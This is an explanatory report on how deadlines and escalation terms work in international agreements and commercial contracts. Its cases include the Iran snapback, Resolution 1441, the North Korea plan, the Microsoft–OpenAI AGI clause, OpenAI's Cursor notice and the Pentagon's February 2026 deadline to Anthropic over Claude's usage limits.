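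The E3 have not got what they asked for. In October 2026 the head of the IAEA told the Council that Iran had not given inspectors the information and access needed to verify its declared material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). Inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant. On 2 December Iran wrote to the UN that the resolution had expired and that nobody had a mandate even to report on it (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*, 2026).

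Blaming this on the clause alone would be unfair, because the bombing in June 2025 gave Iran a new reason to hide its uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that was still unresolved in December. Nobody can separate the effects of the sanctions from those of the attacks, so the case is better evidence about whether a penalty can take effect automatically than about whether it changes the target's behaviour.

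### Resolution 1441 and the missing rule

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on Iraq on 8 November 2002. The resolution found Iraq in "material breach" of the duty the Council had imposed after the 1991 Gulf War to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. It also gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had seven days to confirm that it would comply and 30 days to submit a full declaration of its weapons programmes. UN inspectors had 45 days to resume their work and had to update the Council 60 days after that.

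Iraq met these dates. It accepted the resolution within a week, inspectors returned on 27 November, and on 7 December it delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages. Governments then argued over whether the declaration was complete and whether Iraq was cooperating fully, and meeting the deadlines could not settle either question. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had held no stockpiles of these weapons before the invasion. This made the demand unusually hard to satisfy, because a complete declaration would have looked much like concealment.

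Under paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441, false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would constitute a "further material breach", which the inspectors would report to the Council. Paragraph 12 required the Council to then meet immediately to "consider the situation". Paragraph 13 recalled that the Council had repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences". The resolution did not include the phrase "all necessary means", which the Council had used to authorise force against Iraq in 1990. It also did not specify what would happen if the Council met and failed to agree.

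The members knew about this gap when they voted. France, Russia and China declared jointly that the resolution excluded any automatic use of force and that a further breach would be for the Council to deal with. The American ambassador agreed that it contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", but added that it did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions. The vagueness probably helped make the vote unanimous, and it allowed each side to claim later that it had voted for its own reading.

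Early in 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain sought a second resolution. A revised draft gave Iraq until 17 March to show full cooperation. They withdrew the draft when it became clear that it would fail. President Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq, and the invasion began on 20 March.

Britain argued that the authority to use force dated from 1990, that the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended this authority, and that a material breach of the ceasefire terms revived it. It read "consider" in paragraph 12 as requiring a discussion but not a decision. The attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had advised on 7 March that a further resolution would be the safest legal course, though he thought a reasonable case existed without one. Critics replied that a power to start a war is too serious to infer from silence, and that a duty to report to the Council makes little sense if individual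 members can decide what the report means.

The British argument amounts to an unwritten snapback of the authority to use force. Paragraph 12 of Resolution 2231 contains an explicit snapback and specifies the hour it takes effect. A dispute still arose in 2025, but the explicit text limited it to whether the E3 had triggered the snapback properly.

### The 2007 plan for North Korea

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. On 13 February 2007, at the Six-Party Talks, it agreed with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States on a plan of reciprocal steps, based on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action". Within sixty days, North Korea would shut down and seal its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and readmit IAEA inspectors. In the same period, the others would begin delivering 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil, and the United States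 would begin the process of removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

The February text set no date for the next phase, in which North Korea would declare all its nuclear programmes and disable its existing facilities. In return, it would receive aid equivalent to up to a million tons of oil, including the first 50,000 tons. The plan included no penalty, but if one side did not act, the other could withhold its next instalment.

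Yongbyon was still running when the sixty days ended on 14 April. North Korea was waiting for about $25 million that had been frozen in a Macau bank since 2005, when the US Treasury accused the bank of laundering money. The February plan did not mention this money, although the American negotiator had separately promised to resolve the matter. Even after Washington agreed to its release, banks were reluctant to handle it, and the transfer took until June. North Korea shut down Yongbyon in July, and the IAEA verified it. The plan survived the three-month delay because neither side had to punish the other for it.

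The sequence broke down over verification. In October 2007 the parties set a deadline of 31 December for the declaration and the disabling work. North Korea delivered its declaration in June 2008 and blew up Yongbyon's cooling tower the next day. The United States then delayed the promised removal of North Korea from its terrorism list until North Korea accepted a plan for checking the declaration. North Korea objected that this was not one of the steps agreed for that phase, and in August it stopped disabling the plant. The United States removed North Korea from the list in October, based on largely oral understandings about verification, but talks on a written protocol failed in December. After the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch in April 2009, North Korea left the talks and expelled the inspectors, and in May it tested a second nuclear weapon.

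Dividing the deal into small steps limited how much either side could lose by going first. But the parties had scheduled the declaration without agreeing on how to check it, so when they reached that step, each could plausibly say the other had to act next.

### The general law of treaties

States that write no escalation terms into a treaty fall back on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has signed it but not ratified it, and France has not joined, though international courts treat many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. The convention does not directly govern the three cases above, because Security Council resolutions bind states through the UN Charter and the US government described the JCPOA as political commitments, not a treaty.

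Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. An ultimatum backed by an unlawful threat of invasion therefore cannot produce a valid treaty. The article does not cover economic pressure. A group of developing countries proposed including it at the conference that drafted the convention, but settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A state that signed an AI agreement to end a chip embargo probably could not use Article 52 to escape the agreement. Contract law's rules on duress are broader in some respects.

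Article 60 defines a material breach as an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for ending or suspending all or part of the treaty, but the treaty does not end automatically. In a treaty with more parties, the others can expel the offender or end the treaty only by unanimous agreement, though a state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any terms on breach in the treaty itself take precedence over these rules.

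Under Article 65, a state that wants to act on a breach must notify the other parties in writing of the measure it proposes and its reasons. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency, and may go ahead if no party objects. If one does, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. After twelve months without one, either side can generally request conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report. An accused state will nearly always object, so the dispute is rarely resolved by the end of the three months.

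In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned its part of the work, and in May 1992 it gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty, complaining that Czechoslovakia was preparing to divert the river on its own. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the termination was premature because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted the river when Hungary gave notice. The court also held that Hungary's own earlier breaches had prejudiced its right to terminate. Russia and Iran make a similar argument against the E3, but the E3 deny having broken the JCPOA, whereas Hungary had openly stopped work.

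### Three drafting choices

The texts differ on who decides that a breach has occurred, what happens if nobody decides, and whether the right to escalate expires.

| Text | Who decides on a breach | If nobody decides | Does the right expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 2231 | Any participant that believes there is one | Sanctions return | Yes, on 18 October 2025 |
| Resolution 1441 | Disputed: the Council, or members acting alone | Disputed | No date |
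| 2007 North Korea plan | Each party for itself | The next instalment waits | No date |
| Vienna Convention | The complaining state, subject to objection | After an objection, the treaty normally continues | No date, but a state can lose the right by acquiescing |

Letting the complaining party decide is fast, and it prevents the accused party's allies from protecting it. But it also creates a risk of abuse and disputes over who counts as a party, which arose when the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran in 2020 and when European states did so in 2025. A list of the states entitled to complain, with a rule on when a state drops off it, would have settled much of this dispute in advance. The drafters could also have required an inspectorate to confirm specified facts before the deadline began to run. The IAEA's reports supplied the evidence against Iran, but under Resolution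 2231 they were neither necessary nor sufficient for a notification.

The default matters most when a decision needs the consent of opposing parties, because they will often fail to agree, and whoever benefits from the default can wait. Drafters should therefore consider whether it would be worse for a penalty to return without good cause or for a breach to go unpunished. They should also write defaults that keep the people who carry out the penalty in place. Russia and China would have had much less to block if a clause had kept the last committee chair in office until members agreed on a successor, and had renewed the experts' mandate unless the Council voted to end it.

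An expiry date on the right to trigger a penalty reassures the party under threat that the threat will end. But it also encourages that party to stall, and it pushes the holder of the right to act before the date, even if a few more months of talks would serve both sides better. A permanent right avoids this rush but gives the threatened party less assurance. One compromise is to let the process finish for any complaint made before the expiry date. Under such a rule, the E3 could have waited until 18 October to complain, and the thirty days of bargaining would have followed that date instead of taking up the last month before it.

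## How do commercial contracts turn a missed deadline into a remedy?

Missing a deadline in a commercial contract usually starts a procedure. The injured party gives notice, allows the other side time to fix the problem, and only then suspends its own performance, ends the contract or claims damages. Unlike Iran or the E3, it can normally ask a court or an arbitrator whether there was a breach. But a ruling may take months or years, so the party often has to act first and face the consequences if it was wrong. The law also limits how large an agreed penalty can be and, to a lesser extent, how much pressure one side can put on the other. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and with the coding tool Cursor both contained rights that depended on an event rather than a breach. In both cases the parties agreed new terms before those rights took full effect.

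### One breach, from notice to damages

On 3 March the clinic sends its billing supplier a written fault report under their contract. In it, the clinic should describe the double charging, cite the clause it relies on and state that the ten-day cure period has begun. A phone call may not start that period if the contract requires written notice to a particular address.

If the software still double-charges patients after 13 March, the clinic may withhold $1,000 of its $5,000 monthly fee. This partial suspension leaves the contract in force and is easy to reverse. A supplier of hosted software can similarly suspend part of a customer's service by switching off one feature or blocking one group of users.

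On 2 April, thirty days after the report, the clinic gives two weeks' notice, and on 16 April it leaves. The contract expressly allows this. Without such a clause, the clinic could generally terminate only for a serious breach, which American lawyers call a material breach. Double-charging patients would probably qualify, but a misplaced logo on the invoice would not. If it turns out that the clinic's own staff had been entering visits twice, the clinic had no right to leave, and the supplier can claim its lost profit.

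Damages aim to put the clinic where it would have been if the supplier had done its job. Suppose replacement software costs $1,000 a month more than the old software ($6,000 instead of $5,000), the old contract had eight months left, and staff spent $3,000 worth of time correcting bills. The clinic can claim $11,000, minus any money it withheld to cover the same loss. It can't recover losses it could reasonably have avoided, such as those from leaving the faulty software running to build up a larger claim. Many software contracts also cap damages, often at a year's fees, and exclude lost profits. If the cap is low, the right to suspend or end the contract may be more valuable than the right to sue.

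### Cure notices and show-cause notices

The US government uses a more formal version of this sequence. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchasing, has a standard default clause for fixed-price contracts (52.249-8). If the contractor misses the delivery date, the agency may terminate immediately. If the contractor is making too little progress or breaking some other term, the agency must first send a cure notice and allow at least ten days to fix the problem. In the standard notice, the agency states that the failure is "endangering performance of the contract" and that the government may terminate unless the contractor cures it in time.

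If the delivery date has passed or is too close to allow a ten-day cure period, an agency can send the contractor a show-cause notice asking why the agency should not terminate the contract. The contractor has ten days to show that something beyond its control, such as a flood, caused the failure. The agency may treat silence as an admission that the contractor has no excuse. Under the standard form, the government does not waive its rights by accepting late work in the meantime.

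A contractor that loses its contract for default may have to pay the government's extra cost of buying the same thing elsewhere. If a court later finds the termination unjustified, the clause treats it as a termination for convenience, which the government may order without any breach. The contractor then recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. The government therefore risks less than the clinic by terminating wrongly, and has less reason to hesitate.

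Agencies buy many software subscriptions as commercial services under a shorter clause (52.212-4), which also allows termination if the contractor fails to give "adequate assurances of future performance" on request. The agency must still send a cure notice first unless the problem is late delivery.

These are the rules as they stood before the government began overhauling the whole regulation in 2025. Agencies started using the rewritten parts before formal rulemaking, so contracts signed around the same time can contain different versions, and each contractor has to check its own contract. Some AI contracts fall largely outside the regulation. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic, for example, was a prototype "other transaction" agreement, a form Congress created to exempt the Pentagon from most ordinary purchasing rules.

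### Setting a deadline that the contract lacks

A party may have good reason to worry before any deadline has passed. Suppose the clinic has paid for a new version due in June, and in April it learns that the supplier has dismissed most of its engineers. The supplier has not yet broken the contract, but Section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law, lets a party with "reasonable grounds for insecurity" make a written demand for adequate assurance that the other will perform. Until it receives that assurance, it may suspend any performance for which it has not already received the agreed return, if suspending is commercially reasonable. If the other party fails to give adequate assurance within a reasonable time, up to thirty days, the law treats it as having repudiated the contract.

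The party receiving the demand has to give this assurance by showing that it will perform, whereas Schelling's assurance comes from the threatener. The supplier might send the names of its remaining engineers or a working test version.

The clinic has to judge whether its fears are reasonable and whether the reply is adequate, and a court can later disagree on either. If the clinic stops paying because of a baseless rumour, it is itself in breach. Section 2-609 covers sales of goods, so it may not apply directly to an AI model that a customer accesses over the internet. Section 251 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts has a similar rule for contracts generally, without the thirty-day limit, though not every state has adopted it in full.

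Under Article 49 of the 1980 UN sales convention, delay alone allows a buyer to end the contract only if it is a fundamental breach, meaning roughly that it deprives the buyer of what the contract was for. A buyer often can't tell whether a delay of, say, three weeks is enough. Article 47 lets the buyer set an additional period of reasonable length, which lawyers often call by its German name, *Nachfrist*. If the seller still has not delivered when this period ends, the buyer may end the contract without proving that the delay was a fundamental breach.

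In exchange, the buyer cannot use any remedy for the breach during the additional period unless the seller says it won't perform, although the buyer keeps its claim to damages for the delay. This is close to the assurance Schelling wanted, because the law stops the buyer from punishing a seller who is using the extra time. The shortcut applies only when the seller has delivered nothing. A buyer who has received defective goods can set an additional period for the repair, but must still show a fundamental breach to end the contract.

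| Instrument | What starts it | Time allowed | If the recipient does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal cure notice | Poor progress or breach of a term other than the delivery date | At least 10 days | The agency may terminate for default |
| Federal show-cause notice | A missed delivery date, or one too close for a cure period | 10 days to explain | The agency may assume there is no excuse |
| Demand under section 2-609 | Reasonable grounds to doubt future performance | A reasonable time, at most 30 days | The law treats the contract as repudiated |
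| Additional period under Article 47 | Late performance | A reasonable length, which the buyer sets | The buyer may end the contract if the goods have not arrived |

The demand under section 2-609 and the additional period under Article 47 resemble ultimatums, since one side picks the moment and writes the terms. But the law limits what that side can demand. For example, a buyer worried about delivery in June cannot use section 2-609 to obtain a lower price.

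### How a deadline loses its force, and how to restore it

Under the general law, a party can also lose the right to enforce a deadline by repeatedly accepting late performance. Suppose the clinic's supplier must deliver a report on the first of each month, and for a year the clinic accepts it on the tenth without complaint. The clinic probably can't terminate the contract when the thirteenth report also arrives on the tenth. It has waived the date, at least for now, because its conduct led the supplier to think that the tenth was acceptable.

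The English case *Charles Rickards v Oppenhaim* (1950) shows how a customer can lose the right to enforce a deadline and then regain it by setting a new one. A customer ordered a body for his Rolls-Royce chassis, due by 20 March 1948. When the builders missed that date, he kept asking for the car, so he could no longer refuse it merely because they had missed the March deadline. On 29 June he wrote that he would not accept it after 25 July. The builders finished it in October, and the Court of Appeal held that he could refuse it because his letter had given them reasonable notice of a new final date.

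American law is similar. Section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a party retract a waiver by giving reasonable notice that it will insist on strict performance from then on, unless the other side has relied on the waiver so heavily that retracting it would be unjust. In *DeVito v United States* (1969), the Court of Claims held that the government had waived a missed delivery date by waiting 48 days while it knew the contractor was still working. To terminate for lateness after that, the government had to set a new date that the contractor could realistically meet.

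Contracts often include a clause providing that a delay in enforcing a right does not waive it. The clause helps, but many courts will find that a party waived the clause itself if it acted for long enough as though the deadline didn't matter. A developer that sees a forbidden use in its logs and keeps serving the customer for a year is in a weak position to suddenly cut off that customer. It would do better to object in writing each time and either set a new date or state which rights it is reserving.

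### Limits on agreed penalties

A contract can set in advance the sum owed for a missed deadline, but courts will not enforce every such sum. English courts once asked mainly whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the likely loss. In *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court replaced this with a broader test, under which a term is an unenforceable penalty if it imposes a burden on the party in breach "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other party in having the obligation performed.

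Talal El Makdessi sold Cavendish a large stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with it, but he broke the promise. Under the contract, he lost his right to the remaining instalments of the price and had to sell his other shares at a price that excluded the value of the group's goodwill. The court enforced both terms, although neither was based on an estimate of Cavendish's loss. Goodwill was much of what Cavendish had paid for, so it had a legitimate interest in his loyalty, and experienced lawyers on both sides had negotiated the terms. In a second case decided at the same time, the court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who overstayed a two-hour limit in a free car park. The operator had lost almost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in making spaces available to other drivers.

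American law focuses more on loss. Section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code allows an agreed sum that is reasonable given the expected or actual harm and the difficulty of proving the loss. An unreasonably large sum is void as a penalty. The clinic could probably collect $200 for each day of double charging, but not $100,000 for the first day.

The English test is easier for an AI customer to satisfy when the harm is serious but hard to price. A bank that needs to hear about a dangerous fault within a day has an obvious interest in punctuality, even if most late reports would cost it nothing. The English rule applies only to consequences of a breach. If a contract lowers the fee in any month without a passed safety test, but nobody has promised to pass one, there may be no breach. Drafters use this distinction, but courts look beyond the wording to what the clause does.

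### Limits on pressure

In England, a party claiming economic duress has to show that it agreed because of pressure the law regards as illegitimate, and that it had no reasonable alternative. Threatening to break a contract often counts as illegitimate pressure. If the supplier threatens to breach its contract by switching off the billing software mid-month unless the clinic agrees to a higher fee, the clinic may be able to escape that agreement later.

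Threats to do something lawful are much harder to challenge. Times Travel, a small travel agency, earned most of its income by selling tickets for Pakistan International Airlines. Agents said the airline owed them commission. In 2012 the airline exercised its right to give notice that it would end its existing agency contracts, and it cut the number of tickets Times Travel could sell. It offered the agency a new contract if it gave up its claims to past commission. Times Travel would probably have gone out of business without the airline, so it signed, and later sued.

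The UK Supreme Court ruled for the airline in *Pakistan International Airline v Times Travel* (2021). The judges agreed that a lawful threat can sometimes amount to duress, but disagreed about when. Lord Hodge, for the majority, limited such duress to reprehensible conduct that courts have long called unconscionable, such as exploiting knowledge of someone's crime to extract a benefit. Lord Burrows would have asked whether the party making the threat made its demand in bad faith, knowing that it had no valid defence to the claim it wanted the other side to give up. The airline had genuinely believed that it did not owe the commission Times Travel claimed, so it won on either approach. The court also refused to treat unequal bargaining power as duress by itself.

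The American Restatement is somewhat wider. Under section 176, a threat can be improper if it breaches the duty of good faith under an existing contract, or if it uses power for "illegitimate ends" and produces unfair terms. But American courts are reluctant to overturn commercial bargains. In both countries, a developer that may lawfully stop supplying a customer can usually demand stricter terms as a condition of continuing. The notice period provides most of the customer's protection, because it gives the customer time to find another supplier.

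### Microsoft, OpenAI and the arrival of AGI

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. Their agreement attached major consequences to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which might never happen. AGI's arrival would not put either party in breach, so it was a condition in the Restatement's sense and needed no cure period. The parties still needed a usable definition of AGI and someone to decide whether it had been met.

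The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes the definition of AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The definition did not specify which work to count, how to measure performance or how long a system had to stay ahead. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights covered only technology from before that point. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test that required OpenAI's systems to be capable of generating about $100 billion in profit for its early investors. That test would be easier to check than the verbal definition, though it measures commercial success as much as intelligence.

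OpenAI had the power to declare AGI and a strong interest in doing so, because the declaration could free it from obligations to Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft could do little except sue over what the definition meant. Press reports in 2025 said Microsoft was pushing for changes to the clause. In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

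Microsoft and OpenAI also reduced what depended on a finding of AGI. Microsoft would now keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. The panel's finding would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, if that had not already expired in 2030. The panel made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI opportunistically, but its members would have had to use the same vague definition. OpenAI also kept control of the timing, because the panel could not verify AGI until OpenAI declared it.

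On 27 April 2026 the companies removed the AGI clause altogether.

| Microsoft's right | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Exclusive sale of OpenAI's models through its cloud | Until the panel verified AGI | Ended, though products still launch first on Microsoft's cloud |
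| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, with a cap |
| Access to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if that came first | OpenAI winds down transfers beyond what Microsoft needs to sell products |

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the licence ends in 2032 regardless of how far the technology advances, while The Irish Times describes a non-exclusive licence that continues after 2032. The Decoder calls the revenue cap an overall cap, but a person familiar with the deal told The Irish Times that it was probably annual. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reports a further revision in July, but the loss of exclusivity it describes was already part of the April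 terms.

A dispute over a different clause prompted the renegotiation. OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft thought this might break their existing contract, according to reporting by The Information that The Decoder cites. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for removing the AGI clause. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company did so "in return for certainty."

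Continental lawyers would say that the parties replaced a condition with a time term. A calendar date requires no definition of intelligence and no panel, and neither company can trigger the 2030 date early by making an announcement. The date also stays the same however capable the models become, which is acceptable if the parties mainly want to divide money. But a date would be a poor substitute for a condition in a clause meant to take effect when a model becomes dangerous.

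### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, on 14 August 2026. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a competitor of OpenAI. On 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it meant to end its contract to supply models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control (a change in who owned the customer). OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

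OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated those terms. Musk had acknowledged that xAI used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of a breach, but past violations by companies under the same owner resemble the "reasonable grounds for insecurity" in section 2-609. A demand under that rule, or a contractual version of it, would have required SpaceX to provide adequate assurance by a certain date. OpenAI's public notice contained no such demand and named nothing that SpaceX could do to keep the contract, so on its face it announced a departure rather than an ultimatum.

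The cancellation window helps explain why OpenAI gave notice early but set the latest possible date. If it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, its right to cancel might have expired. Early notice preserved that right, and the late date left eleven weeks for talks. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company was already talking to OpenAI about a solution. The E3 faced similar pressure in 2025, when their right to restore sanctions on Iran was about to lapse.

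OpenAI also immediately stopped giving Cursor new models but left the existing ones in place. This worked like a partial suspension. Developers who relied on the existing models had time to adjust, but Cursor would fall further behind with each release.

The threatened loss was smaller than it sounded. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* quotes Truell as saying that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less", and within hours Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for its Claude models in Cursor. Users could also install OpenAI's own coding extension, or connect their own OpenAI accounts and pay OpenAI directly, though Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* notes that connecting an account would not work for autocomplete or background agents.

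Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the deadline instead of cutting off access on 12 November, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* adds that it gave no new date. Such an open-ended extension can weaken the original deadline, just as accepting late reports can. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, OpenAI would probably have had to give reasonable notice again before switching off its models.

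The question did not arise, because on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the product Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had cited in August as a reason for needing stricter control. OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams made the deal possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

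OpenAI may have used the notice to win the protections it wanted, or it may have given way for commercial reasons. Clubic relays guesses from TechCrunch, another technology site, that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing capacity. Neither company has confirmed these guesses. Without the text of the new protections, outsiders can't tell how much SpaceX conceded or what OpenAI could do if SpaceX broke the terms again.

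## What happened when the Pentagon set Anthropic a deadline?

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then used two laws to exclude the company from military contracts as a supply chain risk. A federal court in California struck down the exclusion under one law in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other in September, so Anthropic is still excluded.

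When OpenAI gave Cursor notice, it could cite a clause both companies had signed. The Pentagon demanded a term that Anthropic had never accepted, and it backed the demand with powers from outside their contract.

### The contract and its two exceptions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

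Military users worked under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy, so these limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

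In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

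On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He gave his purchasing officials 180 days, until early July, to add it.

The same month, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. They used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a defence software company, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. The Pentagon says an Anthropic executive questioned this use in a conversation with Palantir. Amodei denied that anyone at Anthropic had raised concerns and told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

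### What each side argued

For the Pentagon, the central issue was who decides what the armed forces may do. Congress, the courts and the president already set limits, and a supplier that adds its own gains a share of that authority without answering to voters. Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the exceptions ruled out nothing the Pentagon wanted to do, but they would still have given Anthropic a say in borderline cases.

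The Pentagon also argued that a commander under missile attack can't stop to ask a software company whether an automatic defence system counts as an autonomous weapon. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, supported the Pentagon in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when the maker of a critical tool reserves control over lawful military uses of it.

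Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Its main argument against autonomous weapons was that Claude could not yet select and attack targets reliably enough without a human, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI can combine millions of these records into detailed profiles, which lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote the existing laws. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

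The two sides therefore disagreed more about where to write down the limits on Claude's military use than about what the military should do with it. The government can change its own policies, and Congress can change the law, but neither can rewrite a contract without the supplier's consent. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon could have relaxed that directive later without asking Anthropic. Anthropic wanted to prevent this, but the Pentagon thought no supplier should have that power.

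### From the meeting to the deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He then set the deadline, which Parnell publicly gave as 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the time as 5:00 p.m.

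Hegseth said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by then, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with any federal agency or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, the government might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence.

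The Pentagon sent what it called its final offer on the night of 25 February. Michael said the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge in writing the existing laws on surveillance and policies on autonomous weapons. Anthropic replied that the new wording made almost no progress, because it came with legal language that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards. On 26 February, Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

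The two sides kept talking. Amodei wrote in a memo to staff, which the news site The Information later published, that near the end the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. That phrase covered the use that worried Anthropic most. If his account is accurate, the dispute had narrowed to part of one exception by the last day.

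At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and that the decision was final.

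### OpenAI's agreement

That night OpenAI announced its own agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. The company accepted "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused, but said the contract still kept limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI relied partly on technical control. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI would maintain, and OpenAI employees with security clearances would stay involved. The contract also barred the Pentagon from using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. If the Pentagon changed its policy, this limit could narrow.

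Critics argued that the surveillance terms were just as weak. In his memo, Amodei called the protections in the original deal "safety theater". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed and that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment stating that the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased personal data.

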